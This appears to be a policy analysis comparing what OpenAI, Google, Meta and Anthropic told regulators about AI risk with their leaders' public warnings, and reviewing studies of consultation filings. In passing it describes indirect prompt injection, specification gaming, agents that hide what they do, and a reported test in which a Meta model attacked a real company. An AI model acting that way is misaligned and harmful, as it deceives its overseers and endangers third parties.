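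### Google's submissions in 2026

Google filed again in 2026, on a subject close to misalignment. NIST had asked how to secure AI agents, and its call explicitly covered systems that cause harm through "misaligned objectives" or "specification gaming", which means meeting the literal terms of an instruction in a way its author did not intend. Over 80 organisations sent substantive comments in March (Wallsten and Oh Lam, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, 2026). Google mostly answered the questions on threats and security practices.

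This call made it much easier for Google to discuss misaligned AI than the AI Action Plan RFI had, because a respondent could do so just by answering the question. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Their summary covers dozens of filings in a few pages, so we can't tell from it whether Google also discussed misalignment. They found that the most common worry across the filings was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. This danger comes from hostile people and can arise even if the agent's own aims are not at fault.

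Google's written testimony for a hearing on 4 June was about cybersecurity. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that Google had "long anticipated and prepared for" AI's effect on the field, and gives examples of tools that its security teams and Google DeepMind had built to find and fix weaknesses in software. The narrow focus is reasonable given the subject of the hearing, but the tone is noticeably calmer than that of Hassabis, who six weeks later treated the same cyber risks as a sign of something worse to come.

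In Britain, Google's witness on AI regulation also came from the parent company. Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, gave evidence to Parliament in January 2026, while Hassabis was discussing AGI at Davos. (The transcript, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), misprints the year.) A human rights committee would naturally want to hear from her, so her appearance is only slight evidence that Google deliberately separates the people who address officials from the people who warn about AGI.

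### Support for a slower pace

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Hassabis endorsed the idea on X. He wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Amodei had put losing control of AI systems first in his list of serious risks. Hassabis supported the slowdown without repeating that warning. His own July essay had already allowed for a coordinated slowdown.

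In its March 2025 filing, by contrast, Google asked the White House to avoid a patchwork of state laws, partly because they "would slow the development of AI". The filing gave no sign that Google might ever support a slowdown that all the leading developers agreed to for safety, though a company could support that and still oppose one caused by inconsistent state laws.

Hassabis had also changed roles by September. On 5 August he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, writing that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come", according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory's operations and reports directly to Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis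 is stepping down* (2026). Hassabis therefore no longer has direct control over how quickly the laboratory builds its models.

It is also unclear whether he was speaking for Google. He published the July essay on his own Substack page, and Axios described it as a personal manifesto, but he signed it with his company titles. In September, he called it "our proposal" and wrote that "we" had put it out. If "we" means Google, the company has moved from asking for voluntary evaluations to accepting tests that could keep its own models off the market. If Google asked for such tests in a filing, that would be much stronger evidence of the change than a post on X.

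## Is Meta consistent, with little said about extreme risk in either place?

Meta is consistent about extinction, because neither its leaders nor its filings seem to have warned of it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has treated the danger as remote, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist until late 2025, ridiculed it. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight, but he and the company have since been vague about what might go wrong with it. Meta's account of the risk has therefore not kept up with its claims about what AI will be able to do. OpenAI, by contrast, told the public about a possible catastrophe but left it out of its filings.

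### Why Meta is a useful contrast

Meta's leaders have not publicly warned of extinction, so its filings are a baseline for comparison with those of OpenAI and Google, whose leaders signed the extinction statement. If the three companies' filings are much alike, then the lack of an extinction warning in a company's filing is poor evidence of what its leaders believe.

Meta is an imperfect control, though. It released the weights of its Llama models openly, so rules against releasing dangerous models would restrict Meta more than its rivals. That commercial interest could explain why it says little about extreme risk just as well as its leaders' beliefs could.

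### LeCun and Zuckerberg on existential risk

LeCun was by far the more outspoken of the two. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement. Two weeks after the statement came out, LeCun told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were "complete B.S."

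LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He also thought that language models would not lead to human-level AI, and that engineers would build guardrails into the goals of any systems that did. People who fear loss of control mostly dispute this last claim, because they doubt that anyone knows how to give a very capable system exactly the goals its developers intend. In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI.

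Zuckerberg was milder. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In a public letter that July, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", he acknowledged that some people worried about models that copy themselves or pursue goals that harm humanity, but called the worst cases "science fiction scenarios". He thought open models were safer in this respect because more people can inspect them. He seemed more worried that one company or government might have far more powerful AI than everyone else.

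### The filing of March 2024

Meta's early answers to governments matched these views. Before the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, it described its safety policies in a document. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* (2023) summarises that document as a set of commitments on testing, security, privacy and transparency.

Meta's 48-page answer to NTIA's 2024 call on open weights is a better test, because NTIA asked directly about the harm people might do with the models, including which risks were the most severe and which the most likely. Meta (2024) answered with the harm regulation might do to American industry, writing that "the most severe risk would be if the U.S. were to adopt restrictions" on open models while other countries kept investing in them.

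Meta said it had tested whether Llama 2 could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and had hired outside experts to help test later models, with an emphasis on chemical and biological risks. It evidently thought these dangers worth checking for, but it did not name them when asked about the most severe risks.

NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release. Meta replied that it knew of no method that would work against a determined, well-resourced actor. Release is therefore irreversible in practice, so the checks made beforehand matter a great deal.

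Meta defended open release by arguing that closed models can leak too and that outside researchers find flaws in open ones faster. It also asked officials to consider only "marginal risk", which is how much an open model adds to what people can already do with older technology or closed models. Its example was phishing, since criminals used fake emails to steal information long before language models existed. The argument works well for phishing, but it is less reassuring about a model that can do something dangerous that no earlier tool could, because nearly all of the risk from that model would be marginal risk.

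Meta opposed "hard law" for now. It rejected computing power as a measure of danger, including the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, because smaller models might become just as risky with much less computing. But it asked the government to fund the US AI Safety Institute adequately and speed up its work.

Meta's filing is consistent with what Zuckerberg said in his interview with Patel the following month. The company told NTIA that it was "not dogmatic" about openness. It had not released a model that reconstructs images from brain activity, and had limited access to Audiobox, a tool that could be used to impersonate voices. Zuckerberg told Patel much the same about future models. Neither he nor the company described an AI system escaping human control as a likely danger.

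### The filing of March 2025

Two days after the deadline for responses to the AI Action Plan RFI, Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Meta had presumably filed but, unlike its competitors, had not publicised its proposals. Meta gave a copy to the technology newsletter Platformer. The government released all the comments on 24 April, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

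The 2025 column below draws on that round-up and on Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

| Subject | To NTIA, March 2024 | To the White House, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Restrictions would cost the United States its lead | Export controls would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the world's standard |
| Use by government | Agencies already use Llama 2 or propose to | Agencies should use open models wherever possible |
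| Copyright | Generative AI is a neutral tool, like a camera | The president should declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use |
| Regulation | Congress should pass bipartisan legislation based on common standards | Differing state rules raise costs and stifle innovation |
| Safety | Fund the AI Safety Institute and develop tests for dangers such as CBRN weapons | The word "safety" does not appear |

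The last row comes from Platformer, which found the word "safety" once in OpenAI's filing and once in Google's. Anthropic's filing used it only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. Counting a word is a crude test, since a company can write about bioweapons without using it. But the count shows that Meta did not mention the AI Safety Institute by name, a year after asking for it to be properly funded. Neither press account reports any warning from Meta about catastrophic risk.

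Meta had published such a warning only weeks earlier. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 committed the company to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable certain catastrophes, through cyberattacks or through chemical and biological weapons, if it could not reduce the risk enough. The framework did not cover AI systems that escape control, so it was consistent with LeCun's views on that subject. But if Meta left its concerns about weapons out of the filing, as the press accounts suggest, then the contrast company also has a gap between its filing and what it said in public, in this case in a policy document rather than an interview.

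Meta also seems to have been selective about China. It warned that China might set the global standard for AI but, as Platformer pointed out, did not mention researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta had been presenting Llama as an asset to American security since at least November 2024, when *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) described how cloud companies were hosting the model for government agencies with sensitive data. Both the Chinese and American uses were possible because Meta lets almost anyone download Llama.

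An official who read all four companies' filings could have seen that Anthropic was the most worried. OpenAI and Google mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, which Meta apparently did not. But little in the filings would have suggested that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war, while Meta's leaders had not.

### Personal superintelligence and the EU code

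On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a short essay called "Personal Superintelligence". He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. He said Meta aimed to give everyone a superintelligence to help with their goals. He conceded that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, but he did not say what the concerns were.

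Meta's scientific leadership was changing too. The company had hired Alexandr Wang that summer to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. In March, Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, the organiser of the extinction statement. The paper treats losing control of superintelligence as a serious threat. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found his own company. His ridicule is good evidence of what Meta's best-known scientist believed before then, but not of what the people now running its AI work believe.

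Meta's formal positions from the same weeks show no such change. On 18 July, Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code asks developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Kaplan objected that the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in AI Magazine, 2025).

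Meta's complaint was about the rules and did not deny the dangers, and Meta still had to obey the Act. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, and so agreed to assess loss of control for European regulators, though none of the three had warned the White House about it that spring. Their signatures are weaker evidence than a warning in their own words, because independent experts appointed by the EU drafted the code. Still, Meta turned down a formal commitment to look for this danger, and less than two weeks later its chief executive declared superintelligence to be in sight.

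In Washington, Kaplan praised the finished AI Action Plan the day after President Trump presented it in July. He said it was about "creating good jobs, strengthening our economy, and safeguarding our national security", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. A couple of months later, in Axios' sponsored interview *Inside the AI race*, he said policy should secure access to computing power, energy, talent and data to "bring super intelligence to life as quickly as possible" and before China. Zuckerberg had promised care and rigour. That is compatible with Kaplan's call for speed if care takes little time, but Meta's later experience with its Muse models suggests that it can take months.

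The September call on regulatory reform from OSTP, the White House science office, was too narrow to be much help in testing Meta's consistency.

### Zuckerberg on slowing down in 2026

In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that any policy that delayed the release of American models, even by a month, could seriously damage US leadership and let foreign models pull ahead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a post on X, which Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) describes as pushing back against a coordinated slowdown.

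In the post, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without waiting for other companies to do the same. ETV Bharat's Telugu-language news story *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post's full English text.

This delay is hard to reconcile with the August essay. If one month could seriously damage American leadership, a delay of several months by one of the country's largest developers should have been a grave matter, yet Zuckerberg called it "clearly the right thing". He could reasonably reply that other American companies kept releasing models in the meantime, whereas a government policy would hold everyone back. But that also means Meta could be cautious partly because its competitors were not, which is close to the problem a coordinated slowdown is supposed to solve.

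Zuckerberg mainly argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful. He said a laboratory that neglects alignment will lose customers, because people won't want agents that ignore their wishes, and that laboratories also face "significant liability if their models cause harm". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, that market pressure would hold companies accountable.

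These incentives are real, but they are weakest for the most extreme harms. Customers can reject an agent that visibly disobeys them, but may not notice one that hides what it is doing. An agent can also obey its user perfectly while helping that user attack someone else. Liability can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, or from causing losses far greater than everything it owns, because it could never pay for them.

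Zuckerberg came closest to naming an extreme risk when he discussed computing power. He wrote that devoting most of it to "serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement" was one of the best ways to develop AI safely, and that Meta had committed to do this. This clearly implies that racing towards self-improvement would be dangerous, but he did not explain the danger. A little over a year earlier, he had reported the first signs of self-improvement at Meta mainly as a mark of progress. Punto Informatico reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had attacked a real company in early August, during a test by the security firm Irregular, but Zuckerberg did not mention this in the post.

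Meta said little publicly about the danger, even as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, treated self-improving AI as something that might happen. Zuckerberg has still not given a clear warning, so Meta can't be accused of leaving one out of its filings. This is the main difference between Meta and the other three companies.

Meta's formal positions in 2026 were mostly about openness. It signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on certain techniques used in AI development. Microsoft, IBM and Palantir also signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Because so many others signed it, the letter is weaker evidence of Meta's own view of risk than the company's 2024 filing.

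The San Juan Daily Star's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* reported in 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to four people familiar with the confidential request. Zuckerberg wrote in September that using independent evaluators was "industry best practice" and that Meta already did so in several areas. A company may well prefer evaluators it has chosen itself, but Meta had asked the government in 2024 to build up its capacity to assess AI, and two years later officials were having to press Meta to let them use it.

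## What do systematic studies of the filings show?

Systematic studies show that technology companies wrote little about safety in their answers to the AI Action Plan RFI. The studies do not show whether the companies' executives were saying more about it elsewhere, and no published study seems to have compared AI companies' filings with their executives' statements at scale. Several researchers have analysed large numbers of filings, and a campaigning institute keeps notes on what the executives say. The most developed method for comparing the two comes from research on what ExxonMobil said about climate change.

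### Risk language in the AI Action Plan responses

The most detailed study of these responses is *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a working paper that Harvard Kennedy School released without formal review. The researchers read 45 responses closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), five smaller ones, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 universities, professional bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks.

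Carvão and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label every response in the full set by type of institution and by up to two of six "worldviews". The table lists the companies they named as examples.

| Worldview | Main concern | Companies named |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, deregulation and competitiveness | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Google |
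| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM, Intel |
| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public interest AI | Rights, inclusion and public welfare | Few companies |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft |

Carvão and colleagues found that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry's responses, with Anthropic a notable exception. Companies tended to treat safety as a technical property that voluntary standards could secure, and rarely mentioned discrimination by algorithms. Civil society groups asked whom AI would be safe for, and wanted bias audits, public oversight and legal redress. The study's contrast between industry and civil society was therefore mostly about fairness and rights, with very little about extinction.

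Their "safety advocate" label is too broad to show the gap between companies' filings and their executives' public statements, since a company could evidently earn the label without repeating its leaders' gravest warning. They called Anthropic the most vocal safety advocate because of its proposals on testing and laboratory security, but its filing never mentions extinction, misalignment or loss of control. Intel qualified partly by promoting hardware that protects data.

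The national security label has a similar problem. Carvão and colleagues instructed the model to apply it to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition, including comments about export controls. A company that had presented a fear of losing control of AI as a fear of China would therefore get the same label as one whose leaders had only ever worried about China.

The percentages for "civil society" also need careful reading, because they mainly describe private individuals, who sent most of the responses. The model discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society", which also includes governments, PepsiCo, JPMorgan and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The close reading of 45 responses separates these groups and is better evidence.

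Before choosing Gemini, Carvão and colleagues compared its labels with those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99 percent of the time for institution type and 85 percent for worldview. This suggests the labeling is consistent, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) studied the same consultation in *Whose Voice Counts?* using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's effect on life, while other respondents wrote more about its development. The paper concludes that the final Action Plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, including security. Topic modelling can show that a company wrote about security, but not whether it was writing about model theft or human extinction.

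### The comments to NTIA in 2023

*Where are the good policy ideas?*, by the AI research company Imbue (formerly Generally Intelligent), analysed about 1,450 comments from the earlier consultation on AI accountability. It counted 1,262 from individuals, 76 from non-profits, 52 from corporations, 31 from industry groups, 27 from academic groups and two from members of Congress or their committees.

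The study found that corporations generally favoured self-regulation. Twenty of them used the exact phrase "risk-based" to describe the regulation they were discussing, and only Imbue opposed it. Many corporations also proposed remedies without identifying the harm those remedies should prevent. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for strict measures in the same consultation but did not say how badly things might go. The study gave no count for this pattern, so it is hard to know how common it was.

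The Information, a technology news site, reported on the analysis and concluded that companies commenting on AI "are looking out for themselves". It also suggested that executives who warn about AI may have another agenda. The analysis supports the first claim much better than the second, because it covered only the submissions. A company can ask for rules that suit it while its leaders sincerely believe AI is dangerous.

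In its own comment to NTIA, Imbue urged governments not to defer to industry on AI policy. This position was unusual for an AI company and does not look self-serving, but it means Imbue had already taken a side in the debate when it judged other companies' proposals.

A follow-up, Imbue's *The need for trust*, covered the roughly 1,200 comments from individuals. Imbue asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each comment, then checked samples of the answers against those of its own staff and crowd workers. Commenters raised job loss and copyright much more often than uncontrollable AI systems. About 21 percent of them described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6 percent of the American workforce, so they were not typical of the public. Still, the result suggests that a filing that did not warn about loss of control would not have stood out to the officials reading it.

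### How the Future of Life Institute tracks public warnings

The other half of the comparison is what companies and their leaders say in public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, includes these statements in its regular AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, an independent panel of experts assessed eight companies on six subjects (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

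Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mainly on company documents, research and press reports, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again earned the highest overall grade and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place. These grades combine many aspects of safety, so they are a poor measure of how openly a company talks about danger.

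The indicator on extreme risk is much more relevant. The Future of Life Institute's notes for it, apparently compiled in late 2025, describe the main American companies as follows.

| Company | How often the company and its leaders discuss extreme risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both do so regularly and without prompting |
| OpenAI | Both sometimes do; Altman has become slightly more optimistic |
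| Google DeepMind | The company rarely does; its own leaders regularly do in interviews, but Google's do not |
| Meta | Both rarely do |
| xAI | The company does not; Elon Musk has often raised concerns |

The Google DeepMind entry supports the view that the main difference at Google is between the parent company and the laboratory. The notes are mostly quotations with links to their sources, so they are easy to check.

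The institute's notes are less useful for measuring change or frequency, because the institute gives no count of statements and no rule for choosing the quotations. It lists a 2015 remark by Altman about the end of the world alongside his 2025 testimony to Congress. None of the links lead to consultation filings, so the notes quote OpenAI's November 2025 post about "potentially catastrophic" risks but don't mention the filing from ten days earlier that left those risks out.

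The institute's campaigning also affects what it counts as evidence. Its entry for the Chinese company Z.ai records that the chief executive signed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signature shows concern about extreme risk, but counting it means the institute is partly measuring support for its own campaign. Outside reviewers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they work partly from material the institute has gathered.

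### Newer studies of corporate submissions

A filing can also convey a warning through the documents it cites, as when Anthropic's 2023 comment linked to *Core Views on AI Safety*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often respondents cite evidence. It analysed 2,664 of the 13,698 comments in 40 US consultations on AI, after removing short attachments, duplicates and supplementary material.

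In filings of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Businesses cited mostly websites. The average business filing therefore gives officials fewer references to follow and fewer chances to find a warning that it leaves out.

But Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for, so a link to a paper on extinction would count the same as a link to a sales page. The 709 business comments they studied also come from many kinds of companies, so the average may not describe the few that build the most advanced models.

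*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) comes closer to the design needed here because it compares two kinds of statement from the same organisations. It uses the European Commission's 2020–2021 consultation on regulating AI, in which 348 respondents both submitted a text and answered survey questions about their concerns. A language model scored how much concern about safety, rights and explainability each text expressed.

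The model gave almost identical scores when it repeated the task, but those scores barely matched the survey answers. For safety, the correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. One reason is that the model scored whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was, and a company can discuss a risk at length without being very worried about it.

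The mismatch also varied between groups. Relative to other respondents, the 38 business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, while the 15 public authorities expressed less. The business associations' result is, if anything, the opposite of what critics suspect of AI companies. But it is weak evidence about those companies because the consultation predates ChatGPT and the study included no executives' statements. The survey answers may also not reflect private beliefs, since respondents gave them to the Commission too.

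Other research covers a single kind of document. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), for example, examines what US companies tell investors about AI in their annual reports, including a close reading of 444 sentences. The results of a study like this could be compared with consultation filings, but only if the filings came from the same companies.

### The ExxonMobil study

In 2017, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard published *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications*, which compared what the company said about climate change in different kinds of documents. They collected 187 documents dated from 1977 to 2014, including peer-reviewed papers, other publications, internal company documents, and "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of opinion articles.

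Supran and Oreskes recorded each document's position, if any, on whether climate change was real and caused by people. After allowing for doubt that was scientifically reasonable when each document was written, they found that 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

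ExxonMobil objected strongly. Vijay Swarup, one of its executives, argued in a published comment that the study had treated two companies as one. Before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, the advertorials were largely Mobil's and much of the research was Exxon's, so a difference between the advertorials and the research would not show that either company had contradicted itself.

Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with additional documents, reporting that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research while its advertorials questioned the science, that Exxon had also expressed doubt publicly, and that the merged company had continued to do so. They answered most of the objection, but Swarup was right that anyone comparing such statements has to establish which company made each one. A study of AI companies would have the same difficulty comparing Google's filings with Google DeepMind's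 research.

ExxonMobil was more candid in technical papers, which few people read, than in advertisements for the general public. AI executives, by contrast, have given graver warnings in public than their companies have in filings. Researchers can therefore apply the ExxonMobil study's method to AI companies, but the study is no reason to presume that those companies are deceiving anyone.

Supran and Oreskes could also check the company's statements against a large body of climate science. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, so a study of AI companies could determine whether their statements agree with each other, but not which are right.

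### A study that would measure the gap

A proper test would apply the ExxonMobil method to matched pairs of filings and public statements. It could work as follows:

1. Collect every AI policy filing by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta since May 2023, including appendices.
2. For each filing, collect everything the company's leaders said publicly about AI risk in the 30 days before and after it.
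3. Remove the names of companies and speakers, and have at least two people score every text independently.
4. Record requests for policy separately from claims about risk.

Each text should get a separate score for each cause of harm. For example, it might get one score from 0 to 3 for weapons and another for loss of control, where 0 means no mention, 1 a limited harm, 2 mass deaths and 3 a threat to humanity. The gap for each cause is the public statement's score minus the filing's score.

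Suppose an executive's essay scores 2 for weapons and 3 for loss of control. If the company's filing scores 2 and 0, the only gap is on loss of control, which suggests that the company recast the risk as a security risk. If the filing scores 1 and 1, the company softened both warnings, and if it scores 0 and 0, the company omitted both.

Meta would be of limited use as a control, because its leaders' public statements would already score close to 0, leaving little room for its filings to score lower. Each company's policy posts for the general public would be a better control. They have the same corporate author as the filings and a similar style, so any difference would be more likely to come from the audience or the question asked. The researchers would also need to record how broad each government's question was.

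A language model could help with the scoring, but Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's results show that getting the same scores on repeated runs is not enough. People would have to check a sample of the scores against the texts.

Researchers should also compare each company with itself rather than with the average respondent, because the mix of respondents varies so much between consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that firms sent nearly 24 percent of the responses to an Australian AI consultation. Technology companies sent less than 3 percent of the AI Action Plan responses that Carvão and colleagues kept for analysis.

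The main obstacle to such a study is the small number of companies. Four companies might produce dozens of filings, but these would not be independent observations, because companies reuse text, as OpenAI and Altman did in early 2025. The study could estimate fairly well how large and how regular the gap between filings and executives' public statements is at these four companies, but it would provide much weaker evidence about AI companies in general.

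## Did the companies write for the Trump administration?

The companies wrote partly for the Trump administration. Several borrowed its vocabulary in their 2025 filings, and the industry body that represents them wrote far more about "national security" after Donald Trump returned to office. But the extinction warning was already largely missing from the industry's submissions under President Biden, so Trump's preferences can't be the main reason for its absence. They better explain why the companies presented the remaining dangers as security matters.

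### What the explanation predicts

The tailoring hypothesis is that a company leaves out a claim about risk, or restates it as a different risk, because it expects the officials who read the filing to dislike the claim. The drafters may fully share their chief executive's fears but think that including them would hurt the company.

If the companies wrote for the Trump administration, their filings from early 2025 should use its phrases. The same organisations should have described the danger differently before January 2025, when they were writing to other officials. They should also have been blunter, in the same months as the filings, with audiences that didn't share the administration's dislike of talk about AI's dangers.

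Borrowed phrases alone are weak evidence, because anyone asking for a favour tends to use the other person's language. A change over time is better evidence if the writer and the question stayed roughly the same.

### Borrowed language in March 2025

The administration made its preferences plain well before the deadline. In his January order, Trump named "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the purposes of American dominance in AI. On 11 February, five days after the call for comments opened, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He also said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

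The companies evidently took note of the administration's views. OpenAI wanted its proposed federal office to coordinate expertise across "the entire national security and economic competitiveness communities" and to work with "the AI Czar", the nickname of Trump's adviser David Sacks, according to a passage quoted in Just Security's round-up of the filings. Google quoted Vance's Paris speech, and its complaint about "disproportionate attention to the risks" resembled his.

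But groups that had given no extinction warning used the same arguments. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the White House that restricting open models would not "further national security" and would hand leadership to foreign adversaries. It also made a request that officials probably did not welcome, urging the administration to explain how the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk then led, was reportedly using AI in high-risk decisions. The Center for AI Policy asked for realistic drills in which AI developers would have to respond to simulated attacks.

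So respondents could use the administration's language and still raise unwelcome subjects. Anthropic did this too when it asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created. If Anthropic had only wanted to please the White House, it would not have made that request. It seems to have chosen which unwelcome requests were worth making, and to have argued for them without mentioning loss of control.

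### The Frontier Model Forum before and after January 2025

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI developers, offers a better test because it wrote to the US government before and after the change of president. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by March 2025.

Four of the Frontier Model Forum's texts are useful here. Anthropic (2023) published the first, the joint announcement by the Forum's founders. In September 2024, the Forum commented on draft government guidance about the misuse of AI models (Frontier Model Forum, 2024). *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), sent that December, answered questions about AI models built for chemistry and biology. *FMF Response* (2025) answered the request for information on the AI Action Plan.

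| Date | Reader | Kind of AI development promoted | Dangers discussed | Uses of "national security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The public | "Safe and responsible" | Risks in general, with research planned on overseeing AI and on unexpected behaviour | 0 |
| September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | "Safe" | Misuse, including CBRN weapons | 0 |
| December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | "Safe" | Biological threats, and AI that helps people get round safeguards | 0 |
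| March 2025 | White House | "Secure" | CBRN weapons and advanced cyber threats | 13 |

The Forum's wording changed a good deal in the three months between the last two texts. It described itself as dedicated to "safe" development in December and to "secure" development in March. It had written of "safety and security" in 2024, but put security first in 2025. It praised the first Trump administration for recognising the importance of AI standards, and referred to recent national security memorandums on AI without mentioning President Biden, who had issued one in October 2024.

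This supports the tailoring hypothesis, but the change could have other causes. The 2024 consultations were about narrow technical subjects, whereas a national plan is a natural place to discuss national security. The vocabulary was also changing abroad. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Forum used the new name in its filing.

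The dangers the companies described changed much less than the words they used for them. Weapons are the main danger in all three submissions to the government, and none of the four texts mentions extinction. The founders came closest to discussing loss of control in 2023, when they promised research on "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, added that AI must remain "under human control".

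Amodei also contributed a statement to that announcement. The day before, he had told the Senate that powerful autonomous systems might threaten humanity, but in his statement he wrote only that AI could "fundamentally change how the world works". He was addressing the general public, under a president whose officials were asking about AI safety, so he can't have been deferring to Trump. A joint text has to be acceptable to every company that signs it, which may be enough to keep an extinction warning out. Including one became even harder when Meta joined, given what its leaders thought of such warnings.

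The individual companies changed more than the Forum did. In 2023, OpenAI told the government about misalignment, and Anthropic described tests for AI that could "survive and spread". Both left these points out of their March 2025 filings. Writing for the Trump administration is a plausible reason for the omissions, but what the companies told the government in 2023 was already much milder than what their leaders said in public.

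### Blunter words for other audiences

The evidence from other audiences is mixed. Anthropic fits the prediction well, because Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations of a threat to all of humanity four days after the company filed. Google fits only because researchers at its laboratory published their paper on severe harm in April. OpenAI doesn't fit at all in the spring, since Altman's February essay for the general public was nearly as mild as the filing. It fits much better in the autumn, when its November post was far graver than its October filing.

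Anthropic's leaders also voiced their concerns in Washington. While there to lobby lawmakers and administration officials in September 2025, Amodei told reporters that some officials treated the contest with China "like two companies fighting for a market". He argued that this ignored larger concerns about safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025).

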